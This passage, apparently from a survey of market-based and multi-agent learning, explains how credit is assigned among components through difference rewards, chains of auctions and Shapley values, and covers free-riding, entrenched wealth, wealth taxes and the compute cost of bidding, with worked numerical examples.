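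where *G* is the system's reward and the default is often to do nothing. Component *i* can't affect the second term. Any change in its action therefore changes *D*ᵢ and *G* by the same amount, so the component can gain only by improving the system.

Games with this property are called potential games (*Multi-agent learning using Fictitious Play and Extended Kalman Filter*, 2013). If the components have finitely many actions and take turns improving their own rewards, they can't cycle, because *G* rises at every step. This convergence result is much stronger than any for a chain of auctions. But Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, points out that at the resulting equilibria, no component can do better by changing alone, though several changing together might. If the query writer and the interpreter are both idle, neither can raise the reward alone, so it can stay at 0 forever.

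Giving every component the system's reward *G* would create the same incentives, but the components would learn slowly. Suppose 100 components each choose 0 or 1 at random and *G* is the sum of their choices. One component's choice changes *G* by 1, while the others' choices typically move it by about 5. The component would need about 200 trials of each action to detect its effect reliably. Its difference reward shows the effect in a single trial, because subtraction removes the others' contributions.

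Wolpert reports that his group's private rewards, including this one, outperformed a shared reward in many experiments, sometimes by orders of magnitude. In network routing, a shared reward would also require every router to know the throughput of the entire network at each step, according to *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011).

Recent systems of language models use the same idea. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of dividing a team's reward and found that difference rewards did best on its stricter accuracy measures. Approximate Shapley values gave steady credit to routine behaviour, such as integrating other agents' comments, and diluted the credit for decisive steps. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also assigns credit by removing one agent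 at a time, to stop agents from free-riding on a shared reward.

Difference rewards need not add up to the system's reward, because they only guide learning and the components never spend them. If a designer let components buy control with these rewards, the query writer and interpreter would create an extra unit of money on every task. Such unbacked money ruined some of Baum and Durdanovic's runs. One solution is to keep two accounts, with difference rewards to train each component and conserved money to decide which one acts.

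### Information that nobody pays for

Whether a chain of auctions rewards information depends on who owns the state when the information appears. Suppose a plan is correct half the time, carrying it out costs 4, and a correct plan earns 10. An unchecked plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. A component that can check plans buys the turn for 1. If the plan is correct, the component can sell the next turn for up to 10 − 4 = 6; otherwise it gets nothing. Its average gain before its own costs is therefore up to 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, which equals the value of the check.

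If the checker instead posts its finding to a shared record without buying the turn, every bidder can use it and none pays. A checker that can't afford the turn, or can't absorb the losses from several bad plans in a row, has no other way to earn. Components also aren't paid for information that helps on later tasks, because the chain of sales ends with each task.

Marginal-contribution payments can reward components that never own the state, but they don't reward information that several components find. Suppose one component finds documents 1 and 2, another finds documents 2 and 3, and each document is worth 1. The total is 3, but each component's marginal contribution is only 1, so neither earns anything for document 2. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives the general rule that when values add up, a component earns the value of what it alone secured.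 If two components each found only document 2, both would earn nothing, and if the system then deleted both, it would lose the document.

### Entrenched wealth

When wealth limits bids, a rich component can keep control after a better one arrives. Suppose a turn is worth 10 to an incumbent that bids 4, and 12 to a newcomer that can bid at most 3 because that is all its wealth. The incumbent keeps winning and gains 6 each time. With an allowance of 0.1 per round, the newcomer could outbid the incumbent after about 10 rounds, and a single win would then make the newcomer rich. But if the incumbent learned to raise its bid to 10 when challenged, the newcomer would have to save for about 70 rounds.

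Wealth earned before a task changes can also slow adaptation afterward. In Kwee and colleagues' maze, the surviving components all bid 100, and their wealth ranged from about 104 to about 951. Suppose that no component could bid more than its wealth, and that a change in the task made each one lose 10 every time it won. The poorest could bid 100 only once more, while the richest could do so another 86 times. Wealth would protect an outdated component just as well as it protects a good one during a run of bad luck.

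A tax on wealth shortens the delay. At 1% per round, the tax alone halves a component's wealth in about 69 rounds, and the proceeds can fund the newcomers' allowances without creating money. But the tax also erases real evidence of skill, which matters for components that are useful only rarely. The budget results of Yang and colleagues do not show how large this problem is, because their bidders receive a fixed budget instead of relying on their earnings.

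### The cost of asking everyone

An auction for control needs a bid from every eligible component at every step. With 17 components each running an eligibility prompt, as in Economy of Minds, a ten-step task needs 170 eligibility checks in addition to the work itself. Rating the candidates can take far more compute than the work, as in Gemp and colleagues' HotpotQA market.

In return, a chain of auctions assigns credit from a single run. Calculating marginal contributions requires estimating what would have happened without each component, which cannot be determined from the final reward alone. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with two systems in which two components each output 0 or 1 at random. One system uses the first component's output as its answer, and the other uses the second's. Their rewards have identical distributions,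 although the first component determines the result in one system and has no effect in the other.

| Method of assigning credit | Runs for 10 components | Runs for 20 components |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of auctions | 1 | 1 |
| Difference rewards | 11 | 21 |
| Exact Shapley values | up to 1,024 | up to 1,048,576 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore measures each agent's contribution by removing that agent once, instead of computing exact Shapley values. This saves computation but changes how much credit duplicates receive. If two exact duplicates could each earn the same reward of 1 alone, each has a Shapley value of one half, but removing either one leaves the reward unchanged, so its measured contribution is 0.

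A designer can also reduce the computation an auction needs by inviting only some components to bid. A random sample of 20 out of 1,000 components includes at least one of the best 50 about 64% of the time. That may be enough if many components can do the job almost equally well. If only one can do the job, the sample will include it just 2% of the time, and the system needs a quick eligibility test instead of random sampling.
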